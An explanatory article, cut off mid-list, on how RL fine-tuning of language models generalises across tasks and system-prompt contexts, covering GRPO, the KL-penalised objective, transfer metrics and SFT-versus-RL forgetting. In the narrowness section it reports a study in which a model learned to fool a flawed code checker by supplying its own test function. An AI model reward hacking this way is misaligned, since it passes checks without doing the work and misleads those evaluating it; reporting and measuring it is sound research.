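# How reinforcement-learning fine-tuning generalises across tasks, and whether one model can hold several behavioural stances

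## What does reinforcement-learning fine-tuning change in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it to predict ordinary text, then train it on examples of good answers. In the last stage, called reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers and developers adjust it towards those that score well. This stage covers a limited set of prompts, but users send the finished model many other kinds, so much of the behaviour they see was not trained directly. Companies also sell one model for many purposes, and may want it to be curt in one product and patient in another. How the model behaves on new prompts, and whether it can behave differently in each product, both depend on how far a change on some prompts spreads to the rest.

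### From predicting text to answering questions

In pretraining, an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make each token that came next in a huge body of text more probable. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Deciphered*, a survey of the field, that predicting text well is a different goal from doing what a user asks. Lambert (2026) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush and then ran on into what look like scraps of web pages, including a deadline under a gambling law and a note on plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, named the president, gave his dates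 in office and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the first part of that conversion. Developers train the model on prompts paired with finished responses. They use the same loss as in pretraining but mask the prompt out of it, so the model learns to imitate the response, token by token, and not the prompt. The result is a usable assistant and, in RL terms, a policy, which is a rule π that gives each prompt x a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y.

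### Where the reward comes from

RL fine-tuning needs a score for each response, the reward, and developers get it in one of two ways.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives the two responses scores r₁ and r₂. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), so a response that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the responses. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a typical set-up, in which a response scores 1 if its answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

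A learned reward model also has to generalise, and Chaudhari and colleagues argue that one fitted to a small amount of feedback will assign wrong values to inputs outside that feedback. So when a model behaves oddly after RLHF, the policy may have generalised badly, or it may have learned exactly what a faulty reward model rewarded. An exact-match check avoids this problem because it has no learned part, but it works only where a program can recognise a good answer, so it can't be used to judge, for example, whether a reply to a nervous pupil was kind.

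### One update, in numbers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is the most convenient algorithm for a worked example. It samples a group of responses to one prompt from the current policy and compares them with each other. In this example, the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?", whose answer is 408, and the group has four responses. The responses and their scores are invented.

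| Sampled response | Reward from a check | Advantage | Reward from a preference model | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so 408. | 1 | +1.73 | 1.5 | +1.00 |
| 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, so 398. | 0 | −0.58 | 1.5 | +1.00 |
| About 400. | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | −1.00 |
| 418. | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | −1.00 |

The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For the check, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. These values depend on the group's size and on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. The sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, gives +1.5 and −0.5.

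Every token in a response then receives that response's advantage. The update raises a token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if negative, in proportion to the advantage's size. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction in the intended direction, a clipping rule stops the update from pushing it further. The updated policy then samples new responses. The training is on-policy because the model learns from responses it has just produced.

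If all four responses had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. Under the check, the second response's advantage of −0.58 applies to all its tokens, including the correct step 17 × 20 = 340. That step still gains probability on balance, but only because the correct response opens with the same tokens and pushes them up by more. Under the preference model, which in this example rewards visible working and does not penalise the slip, the same wrong response gains as much as the right one. The update uses the scores but not the reasons for them, so other features that high-scoring responses share, such as length, layout or tone, tend to be reinforced along with the quality the developer had in mind.

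Real runs use bigger groups. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question over roughly 144,000 questions. In a group of 64 with a single success, the formula gives that success an advantage of about 7.9 and each failure about −0.13, so training very strongly reinforces a rare correct answer. Lambert describes a dispute over dividing by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division.

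*DeepSeekMath* describes both SFT and GRPO as adjusting the log-probability of each token in a response, scaled by a coefficient. SFT takes its responses from a fixed dataset, and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the model generates the responses and the coefficient can be negative, so training can also make a response less likely.

### The penalty and the ideal solution

Most accounts of RL fine-tuning add a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The full objective is to find the policy π that maximises

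E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π0(·|x) )

Here x is a prompt drawn from the training set D, y is a response sampled from π, r(x,y) is the reward, and E is the average over both prompts and responses. π0 is the policy before RL, usually the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much π differs from π0. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) over responses sampled from π, and it is zero when the two policies agree. β controls how strongly the objective penalises moving away from π0. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it makes the policy less likely to collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

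This problem has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation, building on earlier work:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

π* is the ideal policy, and Z(x) is the sum of π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The argument is short. For a given prompt, the objective rearranges into β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and the divergence is never below zero, so the best choice is to make it exactly zero by setting π equal to π*.

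Suppose the starting model answers 17 × 24 correctly a quarter of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The ideal policy is then right about 48% of the time with β = 1, about 71% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04.

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that depends only on the reward. Two responses with the same reward therefore keep their relative probabilities, and a response that the starting model would never produce stays at zero. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes this as updating a belief, with π0 as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Results from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model give this account some support. After RL, the model did better when the majority answer among several samples had to be right,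 but no better when one right answer among them was enough. It could already produce the correct answers, and training made them more common. However, this was a modest training run on a small model. Lambert, who calls the general idea the elicitation theory of post-training, expects it to hold for light training recipes but not for the far larger amounts of RL used in frontier models.

Some training runs omit the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) leaves it out to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it too. Without the penalty, all policies that put all their probability on top-scoring responses are equally optimal. How close the model stays to its starting point then depends on the details of training, such as the step size, the clipping and when the developers stop.

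### Prompts that nobody trained

The ideal solution is defined separately for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues derive it for the prompts in D and for a "general non-parametric policy class", which amounts to a lookup table with its own row of probabilities for every prompt. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) states the same condition: the policy must be flexible enough to count as an arbitrary function. If a model were such a table, RL on 17 × 24 would change only the row for that prompt, and the answer to 17 × 25 would stay the same. The objective has no term for the second question, so the model's behaviour on it doesn't affect the score.

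A real model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, rather than a separate row for each, so an update on one question shifts the probabilities on others. A prompt's gradient describes how each parameter affects the output on that prompt. For a small update, the size of the shift depends on how much the two prompts' gradients overlap. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses this relation to study how training on one prompt changes the response to another, though computing the full overlap is infeasible even for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites a finding by Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. If this holds generally, earlier training largely determines which prompts'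 responses will change together, before the developer chooses a reward.

Almost everything a deployed model does is in response to prompts it wasn't trained on. The 32,000-token vocabulary of the early Llama models allows about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token prompts. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the prompts in any training set. Tülu 3's RLVR stage used about 10,000 prompts, and the RLHF stage of InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT, used 31,000.

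### New prompts, other tasks, other contexts

An untrained prompt can differ from the trained ones in three ways, and the evidence looks different for each.

A prompt that was not used in training can still belong to the same task, such as 23 × 19 after training on 17 × 24. Developers routinely test models on such prompts by holding some questions back from training.

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning on one task can change a model's performance on another, for better or worse, and this is called transfer. How different a task must be to count as "other" is partly a matter of taste. The RL stage in *DeepSeekMath* used only questions related to GSM8K and MATH, two collections of mathematics problems, and the developers classed all their other benchmarks as out-of-domain. The model improved on every one. But those benchmarks also tested mathematics, some of them in Chinese, so they were much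 closer to the training questions than a task like legal drafting would be. Lambert cites Tülu 3, which had RL on mathematics prompts only, as a model that kept its abilities across a broad set of tasks, which is a weaker result than improving on them.

The request can also stay the same while the context changes, meaning the part of the input that tells the model which application or role it is in. This is usually the system prompt, a block of instructions at the start of the conversation that the user doesn't write and generally doesn't see. Lambert gives the example of an instruction to answer everything in the style of a pirate. The network processes the system prompt as more tokens at the start of x.

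Organisations that deploy a model use the context to request a stance, which is a stable way of behaving that covers tone, caution, what the model refuses and whose wishes come first. Suppose a software company runs the model as a code reviewer and a school runs it as a programming tutor. Both are given the same function, which computes an average and crashes when the list is empty. The reviewer should say that the function fails on an empty list and must be fixed before it is merged, and supply the corrected line. The tutor should say that the loop adds the numbers correctly, then ask what the last line would do if there were no numbers. If the pupil demands the finished code, the tutor should withhold it, because the school's wishes come before the pupil's on that point. With no system prompt, the model uses its default persona, which is probably somewhere between the reviewer and the tutor.

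If a policy were a lookup table, it could hold as many stances as there are contexts, because the reviewer's context plus a function and the tutor's context plus the same function would be two unrelated prompts. Any difficulty comes from sharing parameters across contexts, which developers also depend on. Suppose the company gives the model RL in the reviewer's context only, and the model becomes better at spotting bugs but also blunter. The school gets a better tutor without further training if the bug-spotting carries over to the tutor's context, but bluntness carrying over would be leakage, which means that a behaviour trained for one context turns up in another where nobody wanted it.

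The mechanism may well be the same in both cases, and both are measured by how often the behaviour occurs outside the context that trained it. They differ only in what the developer intended, which can vary between behaviours within a single stance. For example, a model that learns as a code reviewer to admit when it has not run the code should do so in every context. But a model that learns as a tutor to hold back solutions should do so only when tutoring, because an engineer with a broken server needs a fix rather than a guiding question.

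## How is transfer between tasks and contexts measured?

Researchers test for transfer or leakage by comparing scores. The same training run can look like a success or a failure depending on which scores they compare and whether they subtract or divide them.

### The transfer matrix

The most complete record is a transfer matrix. Researchers take one starting model, train a separate copy on each task, test every copy on every task, and subtract the starting model's score. If S(i, j) is the score on task j after training on task i, and S(0, j) is the starting score, each entry is

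G(i, j) = S(i, j) − S(0, j)

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) filled in such a matrix for a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*. Each row represents a copy of the model trained with RL on one task, and the entries are changes in percentage points.

| RL on | Maths | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +3.6 | +7.6 | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| Science | +1.2 | +13.6 | 0.0 | +0.9 |
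| Logic | +1.8 | +6.1 | +7.0 | +1.1 |
| Code | −0.4 | +3.8 | +3.0 | +2.8 |
| *Starting score (%)* | *82.0* | *34.9* | *31.0* | *15.0* |

The diagonal entries of the matrix show gains on the trained tasks, and the other entries show transfer. Transfer can occur in only one direction. RL on logic raised the science score by 6.1 points, but RL on science did not raise the logic score. The science score rose after all four kinds of training. This may be because they all improve the reasoning that science questions need, or because any RL run makes the model better at taking that particular test, and the matrix can't distinguish between these explanations.

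Many of the small entries may be noise. Zhu and colleagues report an uncertainty of roughly 2 to 3 points for each logic and code score, and they list the same starting model at 82.0% on maths in one table and 83.1% in another.

A full matrix takes a lot of compute because each row requires its own training run. It is also hard to summarise, because its columns may use different measures. In *ASTOR*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained four coding specialists and scored them by accuracy, by the share of code that their tests exercised, and by similarity to human-written text. A five-point difference on one of these measures isn't equivalent to a five-point difference on another. Even when every column measures accuracy, averaging them requires a choice of weights. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) weight each benchmark by its number of questions times the number of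 repetitions, so a large benchmark can outweigh several small ones.

### The Transferability Index

A model that gained 20 points in maths and 4 elsewhere is hard to compare with one that gained 5 and 2. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, deal with this by dividing. For each benchmark they compute the relative gain, (after − before) / before, and average it over a group of benchmarks. The Transferability Index is then

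TI = 100 × (mean relative gain outside maths) / (mean relative gain in maths)

A value of 100 means the model improved as much outside maths as in it, relative to where it started. A negative value means it got worse outside maths, provided that it improved in maths. Computing the index requires only scores from before and after training, so anyone can do it for a released model whose starting point is public.

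Both divisions can mislead. Huan and colleagues used SFT to train two copies of Alibaba's pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base on maths solutions, one with long reasoning and the other without it. On tests that need little reasoning, the long-reasoning copy lost on average 65% of its starting score and the other lost 45%. Yet their indices are −41.2 and −250.2, so the copy that lost more looks six times better. This happens because the index divides each copy's loss by its mean relative gain in maths, which was 157% for the long-reasoning copy and 18% for the other.

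Dividing by the starting score can distort the index when that score is low. On other reasoning tasks, the SFT copy without long reasoning has an index of +741.5, compared with +79.6 for a copy trained by RL. Nearly all of the +741.5 comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the SFT copy's score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. Without ACPBench, the same formula gives about −25 for the SFT copy and +15 for the RL copy, which reverses the ranking. The 10.7% starting score is also suspicious, because Huan and colleagues used only the multiple-choice questions, and with fewer than ten options random guessing would beat it. The starting model may have answered in a form that the grader couldn't read.

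The index is also misleading if training makes the model worse at maths. A model that got worse at both maths and other tasks would get a positive score, because dividing one negative number by another gives a positive number.

### Narrowness

For contexts, researchers can fill in the same kind of grid, with system prompts in place of tasks. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, did this for 15 system prompts, four behaviours and two models, which took 120 training runs. They reduce each row to one number. Let B(s) be how often the trained model shows the behaviour under system prompt s. Narrowness is

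Δ = B(training prompt) − mean of B over the other prompts

The mean excludes prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour, because complying with such a request is not leakage. A large positive value means the behaviour mostly stays in the context in which it was trained.

A narrowness score near zero is ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues trained a model by RL on programming problems with a flawed checker, which the model could fool by supplying its own test function. Exploiting a flaw like this is called reward hacking. After ordinary RL, the model hacked the reward in 49.8% of responses under the training prompt and in 41.8%, 54.7% and 53.6% under three other prompts, which gives a narrowness of about −0.2. With an added penalty that kept the model close to its old behaviour when there was no system prompt, the rates were 0.2% under the training prompt and zero under the others, which gives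 a narrowness of +0.2. Both scores are near zero, although the first model cheated about half the time under every prompt and the second almost never did. Zhao and colleagues note that a low score indicates broad spread only if the behaviour remains strong, so the rates need to be reported with the score.

The formula also doesn't account for how the model behaved before training. If the starting model was already blunter under one prompt than under the others, the difference will look like narrowness caused by training. The mean can hide a bad case: a behaviour that appears 60% of the time under one of 15 other prompts, and never under the rest, lowers the score by only 4 points. A fixed list doesn't test prompts that aren't on it, which is a reason to search for failures automatically as well.

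### One invented run under three measures

Suppose a company uses RL to train a model to find bugs, always under the code reviewer's system prompt. It then evaluates the model on finding bugs and on an untrained task, writing a working test, under both the reviewer's prompt and the programming tutor's. It also counts blunt replies. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Reviewer, before | Reviewer, after | Tutor, before | Tutor, after |
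|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the bug (trained) | 40% | 60% | 40% | 58% |
| Writes a working test (untrained) | 10% | 14% | 10% | 13% |
| Replies bluntly | 10% | 70% | 5% | 65% |

In the reviewer's context, the model gained 20 points on the trained task and 4 on test-writing, the untrained one. The relative gains are 20/40 = 50% and 4/10 = 40%, so the relative transfer is 100 × 40/50 = 80. This looks high, but test-writing gained only a fifth as many points as the trained task. If test-writing had started at 50% and risen to 54%, the same 4 points would have been a relative gain of 8% and a relative transfer of 16.

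The narrowness of bluntness is 70 − 65 = 5 points, so nearly all of it carried over to the tutor. Bug-finding is even less narrow, at 60 − 58 = 2 points, but that spread is welcome. A developer who looked only at relative transfer would ship a model that a school would reject for its bluntness.

### Gradients and weight updates

Some researchers compare the training signals directly instead of testing behaviour. If g_k is the gradient of the expected reward on task k, a small training step of size η along g_k changes the expected reward on task j by about

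η · ⟨g_j, g_k⟩

where ⟨g_j, g_k⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients. A positive value means that the step helps both tasks, and a negative one means that they conflict. Dividing by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine, which runs from −1 to 1 and ignores how strong either signal is.

Comparing gradients requires no extra training runs, only access to the weights during training. To make the comparison feasible, Chen and colleagues compress each gradient to about a thousandth of its size by summing entries. In 480 test comparisons, the compressed cosine had the same sign as the full one 92.3% of the time, which is accurate enough for their purpose of deciding how much of each task to train on next. They also rescale the scores at each step so that the least compatible task always gets −1. A score of −1 therefore does not necessarily indicate a conflict, since all the raw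 cosines may be positive.

Gradient overlap can't represent one-way transfer, such as that between logic and science in the matrix above, because the inner product of two tasks' gradients is the same in both directions. It also describes only one small step from the current weights, while a training run takes hundreds of steps and the gradients change along the way.

Zhu and colleagues instead compare whole runs. They subtract the starting weights from the final ones to get an update ΔW for each task, then take the cosine between updates. Between RL runs it was around 0.00001, and they conclude that the runs barely interfere. But two random directions in a space of 1.5 billion dimensions would typically have a cosine of about that size, so the result shows only that the runs moved the weights in unrelated directions, not that training on one task leaves performance on another unchanged. At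 least for small changes, the effect of a maths update on science performance depends on how the update overlaps with the science gradient, not with the update from a separate science run. In Zhu and colleagues' own matrix, RL on maths raised the science score by 7.6 points. Huan and colleagues make the related point that a large change in weights may leave the outputs unchanged, while a small one can greatly shift the model's internal activity.

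KL divergence avoids that problem because it compares output probabilities. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the divergence between the trained and starting models, measured only on the new task, predicts forgetting, meaning the loss of earlier abilities. Lambert gives the fit as R² = 0.96, which would make tests on old tasks almost unnecessary. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, or an R² of about 0.27, and notes that the earlier evidence came mostly from synthetic tasks. KL looks useful as a warning sign of forgetting, but it isn't reliable enough to replace tests on old tasks.

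### What can distort the scores

Percentages are the most common source of confusion, because they can mean either relative changes or percentage points. Zhu and colleagues report that training on several tasks in sequence lowered SFT's performance by 23.1% on average and raised RL's by 24.9%. These are relative changes, equal to about −7.9 and +8.1 percentage points. Elsewhere in the same paper, an average gain of "6.8%" on the trained task is in percentage points.

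Methods are hard to tell apart on a benchmark where the model already scores near the maximum. When Zhu and colleagues moved to a 7-billion-parameter model, it started at 91.8% on one maths benchmark, so no training could have added more than 8.2 points. Hu and colleagues also report odds ratios, which give more weight to gains near the top of the scale. For accuracies A₀ before training and A₁ after, the ratio on one benchmark is A₁(1 − A₀) / (A₀(1 − A₁)), and a value above 1 means improvement. Going from 50% to 55% gives 1.2, while going from 94% to 99% gives 6.3. Because the ratio can grow this large, a single model can dominate an average. Across 18 released models, Hu and colleagues found a mean change of −3.19 points outside the trained domains but a mean odds ratio of 1.32, so the models got worse by the first measure and better by the second. The second result depends on one model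 with a ratio of 8.50, without which the mean ratio is 0.90.

If test questions were in the training data, a model may score higher after training because it memorised the answers. Hu and colleagues removed overlaps between their RL training sets and their tests. Test questions may still have been in the starting model's pretraining data, although subtracting the starting model's score from the fine-tuned model's removes part of that effect.

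Learning the answer format is harder to rule out as the source of a gain. Chen and colleagues gave half of every reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags, and used the same tags for all four tasks. Their model trained only on writing commit messages, which are short notes describing a code change, rose from 41.0% to 50.8% at predicting a program's output. The model trained on that task reached 53.5%. Writing commit messages seems unlikely to teach so much about running programs, so some of the gain may come from learning the shared format. A very low starting score is another sign that format may be involved. Hu and colleagues recorded 3.26% for one model on PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are yes, no or maybe, where guessing should get about a third right. Reporting how many answers the grader could read would settle many of these cases.

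Chance affects results more than most tables show. Because RL is on-policy, two runs that differ only in the random seed can produce very different results. In one of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, the average rate of reward hacking was 23.3% with a standard deviation of 17.4 points. Hu and colleagues ran their two smallest maths tests 16 times per model, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but does not show what a second training run would have produced.

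For qualities like bluntness, researchers often use another language model as the judge. Suppose the judge misses 20% of blunt replies and wrongly flags 10% of the others. A true rate p is then measured as 0.1 + 0.7p, and a true narrowness of 60 points shrinks to 42. The problem is worse if the judge's errors depend on the context. For example, if it rates the same sentence as blunter when it comes from a tutor, part of the measured narrowness comes from the judge's errors. Comparing the judge's ratings with human labels in each context would catch this.

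### Released models and controlled runs

Hu and colleagues used two designs, and the results don't fully agree. In an observational study, they compared 18 released models with the models they were fine-tuned from. In a controlled study, they trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same algorithm and settings, each on 40,000 problems from a different domain (maths, code or knowledge-heavy subjects). Among the released models, those trained only on code gained 15.4 points on maths, while those trained only on maths gained 4.8 on code. In the controlled runs, transfer from maths to code was stronger and more consistent than transfer from code to maths.

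The controlled result is better evidence about the training domain, because little else differed between the copies. Released models also differ in size, starting model, algorithm and amount of training, and any of these could produce the pattern. Three of the five code-only models belong to one family, Absolute Zero Reasoner, so the average partly reflects that family. Selection may also have contributed, because Hu and colleagues drew most of their sample from models with at least ten likes on a public site, and people tend to like models that work.

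The survey of released models by Huan and colleagues has a similar weakness. All its RL models started from purely pretrained models, while most of its SFT models started from ones that already followed instructions, so they had more of that ability to lose. Their controlled comparison fixes this by using the same starting model and maths problems for both methods. However, the SFT model was trained on a larger model's solutions and with a learning rate 50 times higher than the RL model, so the experiment compares two complete training recipes, not just RL and SFT.

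Controlled runs are also limited, because they are usually small. Hu and colleagues repeated their maths run with a second algorithm and with a 3-billion-parameter model from another family, and the gap between trained and untrained domains stayed at about 5 points. This makes the gap more credible for small models, but the much larger models that companies deploy could behave differently.

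## Does reinforcement learning carry over to new tasks better than supervised fine-tuning?

Since 2025, the usual short answer has been "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". This slogan combines the claim that a model trained by RL does better on tasks outside its training with the claim that it loses less of what it could already do. The second has much better support.

### History: the first RLHF comparisons

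In the earliest large test, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on human-written responses to about 13,000 prompts (SFT), then applied RLHF to produce InstructGPT. They tested it on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Raters preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model about 73% of the time. But InstructGPT also had more human feedback to learn from, because RLHF was added on top of SFT and used human rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts.

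The labellers might have preferred InstructGPT because they had taught it habits they liked. To check, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The researchers also split the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a reward model could hardly have done better.

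InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, even though more than 96% of the training data was in English. This is weaker evidence about RL, because the probing was informal and the comparison was with plain GPT-3, so SFT alone may have produced the effect.

RLHF also lowered the model's scores on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible ending to a passage, and on French-to-English translation. Researchers call this kind of decline an alignment tax. It appeared despite a KL penalty, so RL doesn't automatically protect old abilities. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced the decline in InstructGPT by adding a term to the objective, γ · E[log π(x)], averaged over pretraining text, which rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well.

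In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with SFT more directly. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. They also trained models to follow instructions, using harder, multi-step instructions as the unfamiliar test. RLHF generalised better than SFT, particularly when the test inputs were further from the training ones. However, the RLHF models gave much less varied responses than the SFT models when sampled repeatedly on one prompt. Chaudhari and colleagues list this lack of variety among RLHF's known limitations, and add that RLHF models' stated probabilities may no longer match how often they are right.

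In more recent measurements, SFT caused part of the loss of variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked variety through each stage of training, and one of its measures reflects how many distinct word sequences appear across responses to the same prompt. On average over eight prompt sets, the pretrained model scored 1.02, the model after SFT 0.92, and the finished model 0.88, so about 70% of the fall came with SFT. A second version, trained to reason before answering, finished at 0.99. However, this measure covers only wording, so responses that make the same point in different words can still score as varied.

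### Changed rules

The slogan comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, who trained a model under one rule and tested it under another. In a card game, the model had to reach 24 by arithmetic on four cards. Jacks, queens and kings were worth 10 in training, but 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The text-only versions gave these scores under the changed rule:

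| Task | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The starting model could already navigate under the changed rule, so the fall to 1.3% is mainly the loss of an ability it already had. RL's gain on the card game is only 3.5 points. Chu and colleagues also found that RL needed a first round of SFT, because without it the model didn't follow the required answer format well enough to learn from the reward.

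*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces most of SFT's failure on such tests to training prompts that never vary. If every prompt states the same rule, a model can ignore the rule without raising its training loss, and it will then fail when the rule changes. With varied instructions and worked reasoning in the training data, SFT matched or beat RL on the paper's decision-making benchmarks, and it handled both altered instructions and harder problems. One objection is that varied instructions let the SFT model practise the skill being tested, whereas Chu and colleagues' RL models generalised without them.

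The number and source of the training solutions also affect generalisation. RL samples many solutions to each question, while an SFT dataset may contain only one, from a single source. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) removed this difference by mixing its SFT data carefully and giving SFT as many sampled solutions as RL used. SFT could then generalise better than RL, and the paper links the improvement to wider coverage of uncommon solution methods.

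Ouyang and colleagues had already found that the choice of SFT data matters. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, both public collections of language tasks. On customers' prompts, both models did slightly worse than the SFT model trained on 13,000 prompts, because the public collections contained too little of the open-ended writing that customers asked for.

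RL therefore seems to have a real advantage under changed rules when the SFT data are uniform, as they often are. Varying the SFT data can remove that advantage.

### Training on mathematics

Huan and colleagues, whose Transferability Index appeared in the previous section, tested whether training on maths helps or harms other abilities. They evaluated more than 20 released models on maths, science questions, coding, planning, conversation and instruction following. In most models that had improved at maths, the gains did not carry over to other tasks. Training method predicted the outcome better than model size did. RL-tuned models tended to improve outside maths, while SFT-tuned ones often lost general abilities.

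In their controlled runs, too, imitating a larger model's maths solutions damaged general abilities, while RL on the same problems largely preserved them. The evidence that RL on maths improves other reasoning is weaker, since most of the RL-trained copy's relative gain came from ACPBench, the planning test with the suspiciously low starting score.

Huan and colleagues also found that SFT changed the model's internal activity on unrelated inputs much more than RL did. *RL's Razor* reports a similar contrast between two models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, a measure of similarity to the starting model's internal representations was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT.

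### How much each method forgets

*RL's Razor* focuses on forgetting. Its language experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on maths, chemistry questions or software tool use, with the same prompts for RL and SFT. For maths and chemistry, the SFT responses came from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. Tests of general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and coding measured forgetting.

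A badly chosen learning rate can make either method seem to damage a model's earlier abilities. The experimenters therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared only the best trade-offs each method could reach between new and earlier tasks. As RL improved accuracy on the new task, scores on earlier tasks hardly changed. SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial losses on those tasks, and in maths even a small gain came with a sharp drop in earlier scores. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

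*Retaining by Doing* repeated the comparison with Llama and Qwen models on three target tasks: IFEval (following explicit instructions, such as a word limit), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic on given numbers). The responses used for SFT came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the gain on the target task and the average loss on the other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

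| Model | Target task | SFT gain | SFT loss | RL gain | RL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT learned more than RL on IFEval, where a strong teacher's responses are useful examples, but it forgot more in every row. RL also produced little positive transfer, with Llama gaining 60 points on Countdown and half a point elsewhere.

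Some of this forgetting may be reversible. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 in general chat fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, while after RL it was 42.0%. The SFT model may have started to treat every request as a puzzle, since training on arithmetic puzzles seems unlikely to have erased all of its conversational ability. *Retaining by Doing* cites earlier work in which a little retraining, or a well-chosen prompt, restored lost abilities.

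### Why on-policy updates stay close to the start

*RL's Razor* explains the difference with an experiment small enough to run to completion. A small network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so "0", "2", "4", "6" and "8" are all correct for a 4. Many different policies score perfectly, as with most requests to a language model.

Suppose that, for one such picture, the starting network gives each even digit a probability of 15% and each odd digit 5% (invented numbers). RL then proceeds as follows.

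1. The network samples answers from its own distribution, so 75% of them are even.
2. The reward keeps the even answers and rejects the odd ones. Among the kept answers, each even digit makes up 20%, because the reward has no preference between them.
3. The update moves the network towards this filtered distribution.
4. The network samples again from its new distribution, and the cycle repeats.

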